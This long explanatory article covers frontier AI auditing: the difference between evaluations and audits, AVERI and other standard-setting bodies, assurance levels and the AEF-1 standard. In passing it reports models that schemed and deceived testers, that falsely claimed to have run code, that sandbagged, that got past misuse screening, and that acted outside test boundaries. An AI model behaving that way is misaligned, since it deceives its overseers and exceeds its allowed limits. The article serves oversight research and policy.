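# Frontier AI auditing and the bodies that set its standards without doing the audits

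## What an AI audit is and who does which part of it

In frontier AI auditing, an outside organisation examines how safely and securely a company builds and runs the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Its advocates borrow the idea from accountants, who check company finances, and laboratories, which check electrical goods, for people who cannot do so themselves. A handful of non-profits and government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some new models before release, but Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues concluded in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) that auditing in the full sense did not yet exist.

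The terms below follow that paper. Its lead author, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, cofounded a non-profit to promote such audits, but a sceptic could use the same definitions.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI systems within about a year of the best available, or that substantially extends what such a system can do, for instance through further training. A bank that puts another company's chatbot in its app is not a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues focus on frontier developers because many products rely on the same model, and an audit of the bank would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the model. They define the frontier by what systems can do, whereas regulators more often use the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure. Computing power has become a poorer guide to what a system can do as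 developers get more of their gains from later stages of training and from letting a model work longer on each question. They mostly set aside open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to copy.

### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used for a model, or whether a specific commitment has been kept. Assessment means evaluation, verification or both.

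An audit is an assessment that a qualified outside party carries out systematically, against stated criteria, to give other people assurance. The criteria are the written requirements the auditor judges the company or system against. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must have deep and secure access to non-public information. They also exclude a company's internal audit department, however independent it is of the product teams.

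If a developer claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, an outside group would evaluate the model by giving it biology questions and tasks and scoring its answers. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models on biology, did this with two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filter that normally blocks biological content, so the scores reflected what the model could do without it. The model scored higher than every human expert in the comparison on tests of expert-level knowledge. It also did well on longer practical tasks, but those results were less conclusive.

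Those scores are informative but do not settle the claim, because the public product has the filter switched on and knowing biology is not the same as making a weapon. A low score would not have settled it either, because a test can show only the worst behaviour the testers managed to bring out, and a more skilled tester might bring out worse.

A claim can be verified only if it is precise enough to be true or false, and "cannot help" is too loose. A verifier would first have to break it into smaller claims: that the developer's internal tests gave the results it reported, that the filter blocks a stated share of dangerous requests, and that the tested version is the one now on sale. The verifier can then check these by rerunning a sample of the internal tests, attacking the filter and comparing the tested model with the live one. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders have done little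 work of this kind, in part because developers rarely say anything specific enough to check. A developer can also pass verification easily by claiming very little.

For that reason an auditor would not rely only on the developer's own statements. The auditor would judge the developer against criteria, which might come from its published safety policy, the law or good industry practice, and would examine the company as well as the model. The auditor would ask whether managers followed the policy when the biology scores came in high, and who approved the release. The auditor would also check whether any customer, or the developer's own staff, uses a version with fewer safeguards, and whether an outsider could steal the model's parameters and so run it without any filter. The auditor would then sign a conclusion and state what the audit covered, how much confidence the conclusion deserves (which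 Brundage and colleagues express on a scale of assurance levels) and what change in the system would make the conclusion lapse.

An evaluation, a verification and an audit can lead to different conclusions about the same claim. Suppose the model scores above the experts, the filter works as the developer says, and several hundred employees use an unfiltered version that nobody monitors. An evaluation would show alarming ability and a verification would confirm that the filter works, but only auditors would have reason to examine how the employees use the model.

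The boundaries are less clear in practice, particularly at the lower end. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage work. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at their lowest level of assurance, though they concede that engagements at that level would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September 2026 that commits them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Because that wording allows for an evaluator, a company could keep the promise by commissioning a set of tests without undergoing an audit.

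### Why published reports are not enough

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities, its risks and the tests behind the release decision. An outsider might reasonably ask why reading these cards carefully isn't enough.

Much of the evidence is missing. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards differ widely in what they include, often leave out the methods, and sometimes mention outside testers without naming them. Some of these gaps are deliberate and defensible, because the details a reader needs to check a claim about weapons are often the ones a would-be weapon-maker wants. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposes in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) to sort results from biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts only and those that stay private. It would widen access only when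 there is high confidence that doing so will cause no harm. Under such a scheme, the public report on our example would be deliberately incomplete.

Legitimate secrecy explains only part of what is missing, though, and Brundage and colleagues think developers could and should publish more. Where secrecy is justified, an outsider with access can at least confirm that it is. METR, for example, has read the unredacted version of one developer's safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable.

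Even with fuller publication, readers would still have trouble interpreting the results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how a version of that OpenAI model, tested without its usual safeguards, found a way past certain screening systems meant to prevent misuse. SecureBio added that the method would be inconvenient for a malicious actor to carry out in practice. The result alone sounds alarming, and readers without laboratory experience cannot judge how much that qualification should reassure them. General readers also tend to take a clean test as proof of safety. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later, partly to expand on the limits of its tests. OpenAI cautioned that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

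The developer decides what goes into the report while also racing to release the product. Brundage and colleagues compare this to companies checking their own homework. They expect the public record to become a worse guide over time, because developers may use their most dangerous systems only internally, where outsiders can't test them without permission.

### The jobs behind an audit

Outsiders who rely on an auditor to look on their behalf need to be able to trust the auditor's conclusions, and this takes more than the auditor alone. Any audit regime depends on seven jobs, which need not all be done by one organisation.

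- Writing criteria: a standard-setter puts into words what a developer must do, or how an auditor must work. In January 2026 frontier AI had no generally accepted criteria that were detailed enough to audit against.
- Building tests: someone designs the questions, tasks and software that measure a system. SecureBio, for example, belongs to a consortium that won a European Commission tender, and will spend three years supplying the Commission with ready-made and custom biology evaluations.
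- Auditing: the auditor examines the developer and signs the conclusion. It may hire specialists in, say, biology or computer security, but a lead auditor answers for the whole.
- Accrediting: a recognised body confirms that an auditor is competent to do a given kind of audit.
- Overseeing: an overseer inspects the auditors' work and can penalise them when it is poor.
- Paying: in many industries the company under audit chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement known as auditee pays. AI evaluators live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers. Insurers, a public fund or a levy on the industry could pay instead.
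- Relying: customers, investors, insurers and governments make decisions on the strength of the conclusion. If nobody does, the developer has little reason to undergo the audit.

In the yearly audit of a company listed on a US stock exchange, different bodies do these jobs. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting rules for the company's financial statements. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that Congress established after the collapse of the energy company Enron, writes the rules for how auditors work. A private firm such as Deloitte or KPMG designs its own tests within those rules, examines the books and signs the opinion. State boards of accountancy license individual accountants, while the PCAOB registers the firms, inspects their audits and disciplines those that fall short. The PCAOB's record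 is contentious, both because of its critics and because of its own inspection findings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, supervises the PCAOB and approves its standards. The company pays the auditor, but a committee of its board, not its managers, does the hiring. Investors and lenders rely on the opinion, and nearly all of them never see the company's books.

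Brundage and colleagues compare an AI developer's system card to a financial statement, and its safety and security measures to the internal controls that keep a company's accounts accurate. One important difference is that listed companies report profit under the same rules, so an auditor knows what a correct statement looks like, while AI developers may describe the same risk in different terms and set different thresholds for it. Much of the work in AI auditing is therefore in the first two jobs, which finance settled long ago and now mainly has to maintain.

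Finance also has a standard-setter that does not audit. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules, but its influence depends on others, backed by law, to do the auditing and enforcement. The Securities and Exchange Commission requires listed companies to follow the rules, and the PCAOB can punish auditors who approve accounts that break them.

### The question, and what "at scale" means

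In AI, some organisations have taken up writing standards without that support. The most prominent is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage cofounded. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, it performs no audits itself and aims to help set standards for them. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says its purpose is to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". With AVERI taking only the first two jobs, writing criteria and building tests, auditing can become both effective and universal only if people who never audit can write criteria that work, enough competent auditors come forward, those auditors stay independent of the companies that give them access, and somebody can make the developers and the auditors comply.

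An audit is rigorous here if a second auditor with the same access could repeat the key steps and reach a similar conclusion, and if the first auditor had enough time and freedom to find what the developer would rather leave unexamined. Universal coverage, or auditing at scale, depends on how many developers are audited, how many kinds of risk the audits cover and how often they take place.

Few developers worked consistently with outside evaluators at the beginning of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with them, Google DeepMind used them but disclosed less, and Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release. When audits cover only some developers, a developer that submits to them bears expense and delay that a competitor avoids by refusing, and an accident at the competitor can damage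 public trust in both.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or sabotage of models and data, and harms that grow out of people's relations with AI, such as emotional dependence. Outside testers with inside access have mostly worked on the first two, focusing on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture.

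AI audits differ most from yearly financial audits in how often they are needed. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or permitted tools at any time, so an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore examine things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. They would also conduct a review after each major training run, release or serious incident, and monitor the live service automatically and continuously. Current practice is far from this. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release but gave it four.

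Expanding audit coverage makes rigour harder to maintain, because the same small group of specialists has to do the extra work. Brundage and colleagues warn that if demand for audits outruns the supply of good auditors, auditors will be tempted to produce poor audits. But holding demand back until the supply has grown means that developers keep releasing systems that no auditor has examined.

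## AVERI and other bodies that write for auditors but do not audit

AVERI is a small American non-profit that Brundage, its executive director, cofounded in 2025 and launched publicly on 15 January 2026, alongside *Frontier AI Auditing*. According to *Miles Brundage*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, he previously led OpenAI's teams for policy research and for "AGI readiness", meaning preparation for AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people can. He left in October 2024 after seven years at the company. As Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), he learned there that nobody requires AI companies to accept outside checks, so they decide for themselves how much to allow.

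### AVERI's people, money and aims

Six people worked with Brundage at the launch: Sean McGregor, Carly Tryens, George Balston, Grace Werner, A. Feder Cooper and Stone Addington. Max Henderson and Mike McCormick sit on the board with him. The advisers are Dean Ball, David Duvenaud, Gillian Hadfield, José Hernández-Orallo and Bri Treece.

By then AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. At that rate of $6.5 million a year, the money raised would have lasted about 14 months, or longer with the seven staff it had at launch. Brundage listed the donors as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company, Sympatico Ventures, and several current and former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. No donor gave more than half of the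 money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab also offered AVERI free use of their models, which raises a question about its independence, as it would for an auditor.

Brundage's case for auditing doesn't depend on believing that AI could cause a catastrophe. He argues that if AI is an ordinary technology like electricity or the internet, it should be checked as they are. Whole industries grew up to test electrical goods and protect online card payments, and the people who built them weren't predicting catastrophe. If AI is more dangerous than those technologies, it makes no sense to scrutinize it less than a household appliance.

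To illustrate the point, Brundage had several chatbots score technologies by how much outside scrutiny they receive. AI scored far below technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single accident. Scrutiny tended either to jump after a deadly accident or to rise slowly over decades. Brundage told readers not to take the details too seriously, which is fair, since the chatbots produced both the scoring schemes and the scores. But the pattern explains why AVERI is in a hurry. Brundage told Kahn he hoped to get auditing in place before a crisis forced it on the industry.

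That hope has partly failed. Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that AI agents attacked business and government websites during the year as developers tested their hacking ability, and that the heads of leading companies promised independent evaluation only afterwards.

AVERI's stated aim is to "envision, enable, and incentivize" frontier AI auditing. Envisioning means working out what a good audit would be. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the general picture, but Brundage accepts that auditors need much more detail. AVERI staff helped write AEF-1, a standard on the terms under which outsiders evaluate AI systems, and he calls it an early "bronze standard". He wants a "gold standard" specific enough for an auditor to act on and flexible enough to fit different situations. It would have to settle, for example, when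 a company should tell auditors how it trained a model, whether those conversations should happen on the company's premises, and whether auditors should work on company laptops so that the company's security protects what they learn.

Enabling means making audits technically possible and affordable. AVERI builds software for auditors, and one early product is BenchRisk, McGregor's method for rating the quality of AI tests. An auditor could use it to rate a developer's private tests and report the results without revealing what the tests contain.

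Incentivising audits means finding people who will insist on them. Brundage suggests insurers, corporate customers, investors and governments, which could require audits when they buy AI for health or defence. He also wants legal protection for auditors whose findings are unwelcome to a company. At its launch, AVERI planned to analyse the bills then circulating in the United States and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. By taking on this work, which goes well beyond writing standards, AVERI tacitly admits that good standards will not spread on their merits alone.

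### What AVERI says about doing audits itself

Kahn reported that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits, and Brundage told him that it was a think tank and did not want to sign up the Fortune 500 as customers. Brundage's own announcement was slightly less absolute. "We're not trying to be the auditors exactly," he wrote, adding that AVERI planned pilot audits in which it wanted to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". This is start-up jargon for doing something for the first time rather than repeating it for many customers.

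AVERI intends to take part in a few pilot audits, to show that they can be done and to learn what the standards should contain, and then to leave the repeat business to others. Brundage said that his engineers would work with companies on these pilots but named no company. The distinction between pilots and repeat audits is sensible, but if a pilot ends with a public conclusion about a developer, AVERI will have audited that developer.

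Brundage says AVERI will probably also do more of what the PCAOB does in overseeing financial auditors, but it will use "soft pressure" instead of formal powers. AVERI cannot demand an auditor's files, so it could criticise only audits whose details someone had chosen to publish or share. Brundage proposes a separate "PCAOB-for-AI" with formal powers to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It would pay better than government to attract specialists.

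AVERI seems to have strengthened its standards work since January. NPR quoted its director of standards, Patricia Paskov, in September 2026, and she was not among the colleagues Brundage listed in January.

### Others who write and do not audit

ForHumanity is the oldest body in AI with something like AVERI's approach. Ryan Carrier founded it as a non-profit in 2016, and its volunteers turn laws and ethical principles into lists of criteria that an auditor can mark as met or not met, a model borrowed from financial auditing. ForHumanity also teaches people to use the criteria and certifies those who pass, but it leaves the audits to the people it has trained. It has focused on organisations that use AI, for instance to sort job applicants, more than on the developers that train the underlying models. Its criteria can therefore help an auditor check whether a company keeps proper records of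 how it handles personal data, but they are less useful for judging whether a new model could assist a hacker. The number of volunteers is also a poor guide to uptake, because many people can help to write criteria that few companies are ever audited against.

MLCommons, a consortium with more than a hundred members, writes benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for how fast computers train and run AI models. Nvidia, Google, Intel and other hardware makers run MLPerf on their own machines under a common rulebook and submit the results, which rival companies can challenge before publication. This is probably the best example in AI of a non-auditor's work in wide use. It is also an easy case, because speed is simple to define and every competitor has a reason to catch cheating. With AILuminate, its benchmark for harmful answers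 from chatbots, MLCommons graded the systems itself. Safety is harder to measure than speed, and fewer rivals are eager to check the results.

The AI Underwriting Company, or AIUC, has split the jobs most completely. The start-up writes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, software that carries out tasks for a business with little supervision. Separate audit firms, such as Schellman, then check whether a company's agent meets it. AIUC also arranges insurance against the damage that agents cause. Unlike a think tank, an insurer loses money if certified agents keep failing, so it has a reason to write a demanding standard. It also has a reason to write an easy one, because stricter rules mean fewer customers. The donation to AVERI fits this business. Brundage told Kahn that AIUC saw the value of auditing as a way to check compliance with the standards it was writing. But AIUC-1 covers products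 that businesses buy, and a certificate for a customer-service agent would not cover how OpenAI or Anthropic trains its models or what their staff do with unreleased ones.

Fathom, another of AVERI's donors, writes policy. The AI policy researcher Keller Scholl describes its proposal in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Government would set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers meet them. Developers could choose to be certified, and would get some protection from lawsuits in return. A verifier that failed to hold developers to the standards could lose its licence. Scholl thinks the idea is disastrous, and notes that it resembles one that Hadfield, now an adviser to AVERI, published in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. In their version, the private regulators could also impose their own penalties.

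Fathom has had one clear success with SB 813, a California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that it co-sponsored. Politico's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes* reports that Fathom published a letter of support from AI scholars, and presents the letter as a sign that milder proposals were winning over opponents of a more far-reaching bill the year before. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. McNerney's office calls it the first law of its kind in the country. The law sets up independent verification organisations, which must have expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess, and provides for working groups to help identify safety standards. The scheme is voluntary for developers. Fathom has thus helped to decide what kind of organisation may verify an AI system, but the working groups are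 left to address what the verifier should look for.

The AI Evaluator Forum, which NPR describes as an industry group, differs from all of these because its members include people who test AI models. Its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, a non-profit that studies and tests AI models. AVERI was a founding member. The forum's mix of members produced AEF-1, the most concrete standard that AVERI's staff had worked on at the time of the launch. AEF-1 is some evidence that a body like AVERI can help evaluators write rules, but it gives little indication of whether AVERI could write good ones alone.

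More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 in favour of standards for their own trade, Jefferson Public Radio reported. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. They also want developers to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the developer's own safety staff.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group that is wary of AI auditing as a whole, has published guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers. Its researchers argue that an audit needs experts in fields from privacy to mental health, and that it should examine the incentives inside a company as well as the technology. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), an article in Broadband Breakfast, describes a CDT paper that Bogen co-wrote. The paper warns that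 companies may capture the audit system or use it as a "regulatory moat", a set of requirements that keeps smaller rivals out. It also observes that industry proposals mostly concern catastrophic risk, and so may miss harms to civil rights. An auditor who only follows the criteria will miss any harms their writers left out.

Another organisation launched in September 2026. Jefferson Public Radio described it only as a new group focused on AI evaluation, which gathered United Nations officials in New York for the launch and asked McNerney to give the closing remarks. These remarks were probably the 24 September talk announced in the Manteca Bulletin's *McNerney speaking at United Nations on AI safety risks*. Neither outlet named the group, and the description could fit an organisation that tests models or one that writes rules for others. At the event, McNerney urged countries and AI companies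 to create standards committees so that evaluators would have something to work from.

### Organisations that examine developers themselves

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce examine particular models and companies and report what they find, which AVERI has mostly chosen not to do. Apollo, based in London, specialises in testing whether models deceive their users. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version because the model schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic disclosed this finding in the model's system card. Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release the same year and reported that the model often claimed to have run code that it could not have run.

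Of these bodies, METR has the most access to a developer. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR researchers would have much the same access as its own employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They received company laptops, office space and the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and the details of how the models are built. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the removals were justified.

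Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Groups in the middle tier receive less information but may publish without asking first. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

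In January, Brundage asked whether auditors should work on site and on company laptops. Nine months later, Anthropic and METR settled both questions for Anthropic alone, without waiting for a gold standard. Their answer could well end up in the standard, in which case AVERI would be recording a practice that others had worked out.

Yet METR has no agreed criteria for judging the companies it has access to. AVERI is trying to write such criteria, though without comparable access. Anthropic named four conditions for a good evaluator: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. None of them specifies what Anthropic itself would have to do to pass. Six well-informed researchers can usefully explain what worries them, but a reader who wanted to compare Anthropic with OpenAI would need both companies to face the same criteria.

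Some auditors also help set standards, and some standard-setters do work close to auditing. Transluce chairs a body that writes standards, and it builds software that other researchers use to read records of what AI agents have done. METR has published comparisons of developers' safety policies, which others use to judge what a policy ought to contain. Among the standard-setters, MLCommons grades chatbots, ForHumanity certifies auditors and AVERI plans pilots. The most useful distinction is whether an organisation regularly issues conclusions about particular developers under its own name. METR does, and its reputation suffers if a conclusion turns out to be wrong. A standard-setter's reputation is less exposed, because when an audit fails it can be hard to tell whether the auditor ignored the standard or the standard was bad.

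### The argument for leaving audits to others

The model is attractive mainly because it scales. METR has put six people inside one developer, and it would need six more for the next. AVERI can write a document once, and every auditor can use it at almost no extra cost. A body that sells no audits can also set demanding rules without worrying whether a client will hire it again. These advantages lead to rigorous audits at scale only if six premises hold.

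1. **Audit practice can be written down.** A competent auditor who has never met the authors must be able to read the standard and know what to examine and when the evidence is good enough. Rules can settle questions like the one about laptops. They may do less well at conveying judgement. Anthropic expects its evaluators to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, and it isn't obvious that anyone can learn to do this from a document.

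2. **Other people can reuse the tests.** A test built by one team has to give meaningful results when another team runs it on another company's model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR how difficult it is to make results say much about anything beyond the setting of the test.

3. **A body can write well without auditing.** AVERI's authors need to know where audits go wrong in practice, such as which records developers keep badly and which requests they resist. They would have to learn this from a handful of pilots and from the evaluators they talk to.

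4. **Enough auditors will exist.** Brundage expects accounting and testing firms to move into the field and start-ups to join them. He imagines teams that combine, say, a financial auditor, a specialist in breaking into computer systems, a safety researcher and an academic. Kahn points out that the few people who combine technical and governance skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

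5. **Auditors will stay independent.** Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, says evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A standard can forbid an auditor to soften its findings, but its authors will not be in the room when the auditor negotiates the next contract.

6. **Someone can enforce the rules.** Developers have to submit to audits, and auditors have to do them properly. Bogen adds that outside testers cannot change how a company behaves without other tools to back them up, so somebody must also be able to act when an audit finds a problem.

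METR relies on some of these premises as much as AVERI does. If auditors are scarce, dependent on developers or easy to ignore, it makes little difference who wrote the rules. AVERI's model carries extra risk in the first three premises. An organisation that audits can leave part of its method unwritten because its staff know it, and can correct the method on the next audit. AVERI's knowledge reaches developers only through documents and software that other people use.

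The harm would also depend on which premise failed. If tests don't transfer well, auditors can build their own, and audits will be slower and more expensive but still sound. If nobody can enforce the rules, willing developers may get good audits while reckless ones get none. Bad criteria would do more damage, and the damage would grow as more auditors adopted them, because they would all overlook the same problems and sign clean reports.

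## What an audit framework has to specify: assurance levels and the AEF-1 standard

An auditor who has never met the people who wrote a standard needs it to specify which parts of the company to examine, how deeply to examine them, on what terms to work there, and what finding counts as a failure. The documents available by the end of 2026 cover the first three fairly well but contain little about what counts as a failure. That gap is the main reason to doubt the first premise, that experts can write audit practice down well enough for strangers to apply it.

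### The company as the object of the audit

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an auditor can assess one part correctly and still misjudge the risk the company poses. They call it an abstraction error when an auditor treats a part, or a simplified picture, as the whole, and they describe four ways this can happen.

The auditor may look only at the best-behaved system. A developer keeps many versions of its models: snapshots from different stages of training, research models, previews for business partners, versions adapted to a single customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A good result for the flagship chatbot can be accurate but misleading if readers take it as typical. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside tests of its models' hacking abilities use custom configurations with lowered safeguards.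 It also disclosed that, at two of its testing partners, the models had acted outside the intended boundaries of the tests, which an audit of the public product alone would have missed.

Configuration drift occurs when the developer leaves the model unchanged but changes the things around it, such as its filters, its memory or the rules that decide which model answers which user. Loosening one filter can make misuse much easier. Auditors make a mistake if they test one configuration and assume that the public uses the same one and will keep using it.

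Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still help carry it out when software lets it take many steps and use many tools. Conversely, a model that tends to deceive users may do little harm if the developer surrounds it with strong controls. An auditor who relies only on tests of the model can therefore judge the whole system too leniently or too harshly.

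The last error concerns security. A company may guard its public service well but leave its internal servers poorly protected. Thieves who copy a model's parameters from one of those servers can run the model without any of the filters that the auditor tested. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, and suspect that similar cases have not been made public.

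To avoid these errors, the lead auditor has to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. An auditor who knows how much computing power a developer has, and what it was used for, can notice a large training run that nobody mentioned. If the records don't add up, the developer either has a poor grasp of its own activities or is hiding something. Governance matters partly because it helps the auditor decide how far to trust the company's documents. A risk assessment deserves more weight if its writer could have recommended delaying a release without suffering for it.

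A newcomer could use the four errors as a checklist, but they don't specify how much checking is enough. An auditor could spend two weeks or two years on the internal servers.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance by how much checking supports an opinion. The AI Assurance Levels extend that idea to four levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

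Assurance levels depend heavily on access. An outsider with black-box access can question a model and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of what happens inside the model, and white-box access gives a full one. The table lists what Brundage and colleagues consider typical at each level, with their January 2026 estimates of when it would be feasible and what it might cost. They consider the cost estimates very uncertain.

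| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to the organisation | Feasible | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; the model's written reasoning | Organisation chart, list of key staff, written statements about training | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and test logs; records of computing power | Safety documents, decision records, past incidents, interviews in several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
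| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed logs; continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant member of staff; internal messages about safety | Possibly early 2027, if major investment began soon | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspection of model parameters and training data | Full access for several independently chosen audit teams; visits at short notice | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition | Several million dollars a year |

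At AAL-1 the auditor examines one system for a short time and relies largely on what the company says. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, makes a limited attempt to break the safeguards, reads documents the company provides and interviews a few key people. This can reveal abilities that show up under standard testing, safeguards that fail in basic ways, and glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents. It cannot reveal abilities that only a very skilled tester would find, practices that differ from the documents, systems the company didn't mention, or anything the company chose to hide. In the paper's sample conclusion, the auditor finds no evidence, after three weeks of testing from outside, that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Omitting any of those qualifications would overstate the finding.

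The auditor at AAL-2 still uses the company's documents but draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. The work includes:

- rerunning a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they were reported accurately;
- attacking the safeguards at length;
- looking inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which means performing badly in a test on purpose;
- comparing a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the model the public uses;
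- comparing release checklists and decision records with what staff say about how they really make decisions.

This can expose negligence, practice that falls short of policy, and favourable results the company picked out of many, but it cannot expose sophisticated fraud, or problems in areas the auditor did not sample.

At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does, and the lead auditor stays for years. The auditor reviews decisions about training and release as managers make them. Automated monitoring detects changes in the models, and compute accounting, a running record of how the company uses its computing power, helps reveal undisclosed training runs. Such an audit should uncover most concealment and corner-cutting. Its findings are still open to doubt if someone has compromised the monitoring or if several parties have colluded. Brundage and colleagues concede that a person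 convinced that the company would exploit every chance to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes were very high.

Accountants have no equivalent of AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues took the idea from the verification of arms-control agreements, and one intended use is to check that the United States and China are both keeping an agreement on AI safety. Separate teams would verify the company's claims without depending on each other's work. They would inspect sites unannounced, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers who reported unrecorded computing power. The remaining risks would be unforeseen methods of evasion and unknown flaws in long-trusted encryption.

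The boundary between AAL-2 and AAL-3 is the most important one on the scale, because an auditor needs at least AAL-3 to have a reasonable chance of finding lies as well as mistakes and sloppiness. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so both recommendations assume that the company is not actively deceiving its auditor. People who want audits because they distrust the developers would at first get the kind least able to settle their doubts. They would still gain something, because a company that lies to its auditor has to lie about specific facts that the auditor may later check.

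### What AEF-1 requires

An auditor also needs an agreement with the developer, which is the subject of AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". The standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work and leaves them to decide what to test. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes it as a standard on independence, access and transparency, and METR staff helped write it.

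The independence conditions require that an evaluator's payment not depend on the results and that the evaluator disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Brundage and colleagues also draw on AEF-1 for the principle that the evaluator chooses the methods, including what to measure, how to bring out the behaviour in question and what counts as success or failure. The evaluator does not have to confirm the developer's reported result on a test the developer chose.

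Under AEF-1's transparency requirements, a reader should be able to tell from an assessment who carried it out, what it covered, what limits the developer placed on access and what constraints applied to publication. These disclosures don't guarantee that the evaluation was good, but they let readers tell whether a tester found no problems or was denied the access needed to look for them.

An outsider could apply most of AEF-1 without further guidance, for example by checking whether a contract ties the evaluator's fee to the result or whether a report names the evaluator. The access condition is harder to apply. It calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that AEF-1 does not specify when each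 kind of access is necessary. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model conceals some of its abilities. The developer offers black-box access and the model's written reasoning, but the evaluator also wants to see the calculations inside the model. Both can claim in good faith that the standard supports their position.

Charnock and colleagues try to make "sufficient" more precise by separating access to the model, information about the model, and time. They define three access levels, whose abbreviations are easily confused with those of the assurance levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 combines grey-box access with substantial information, for a release that is clearly more capable than the last. AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release decision that depends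 on the result. They link these levels to phrases in the EU's Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice.

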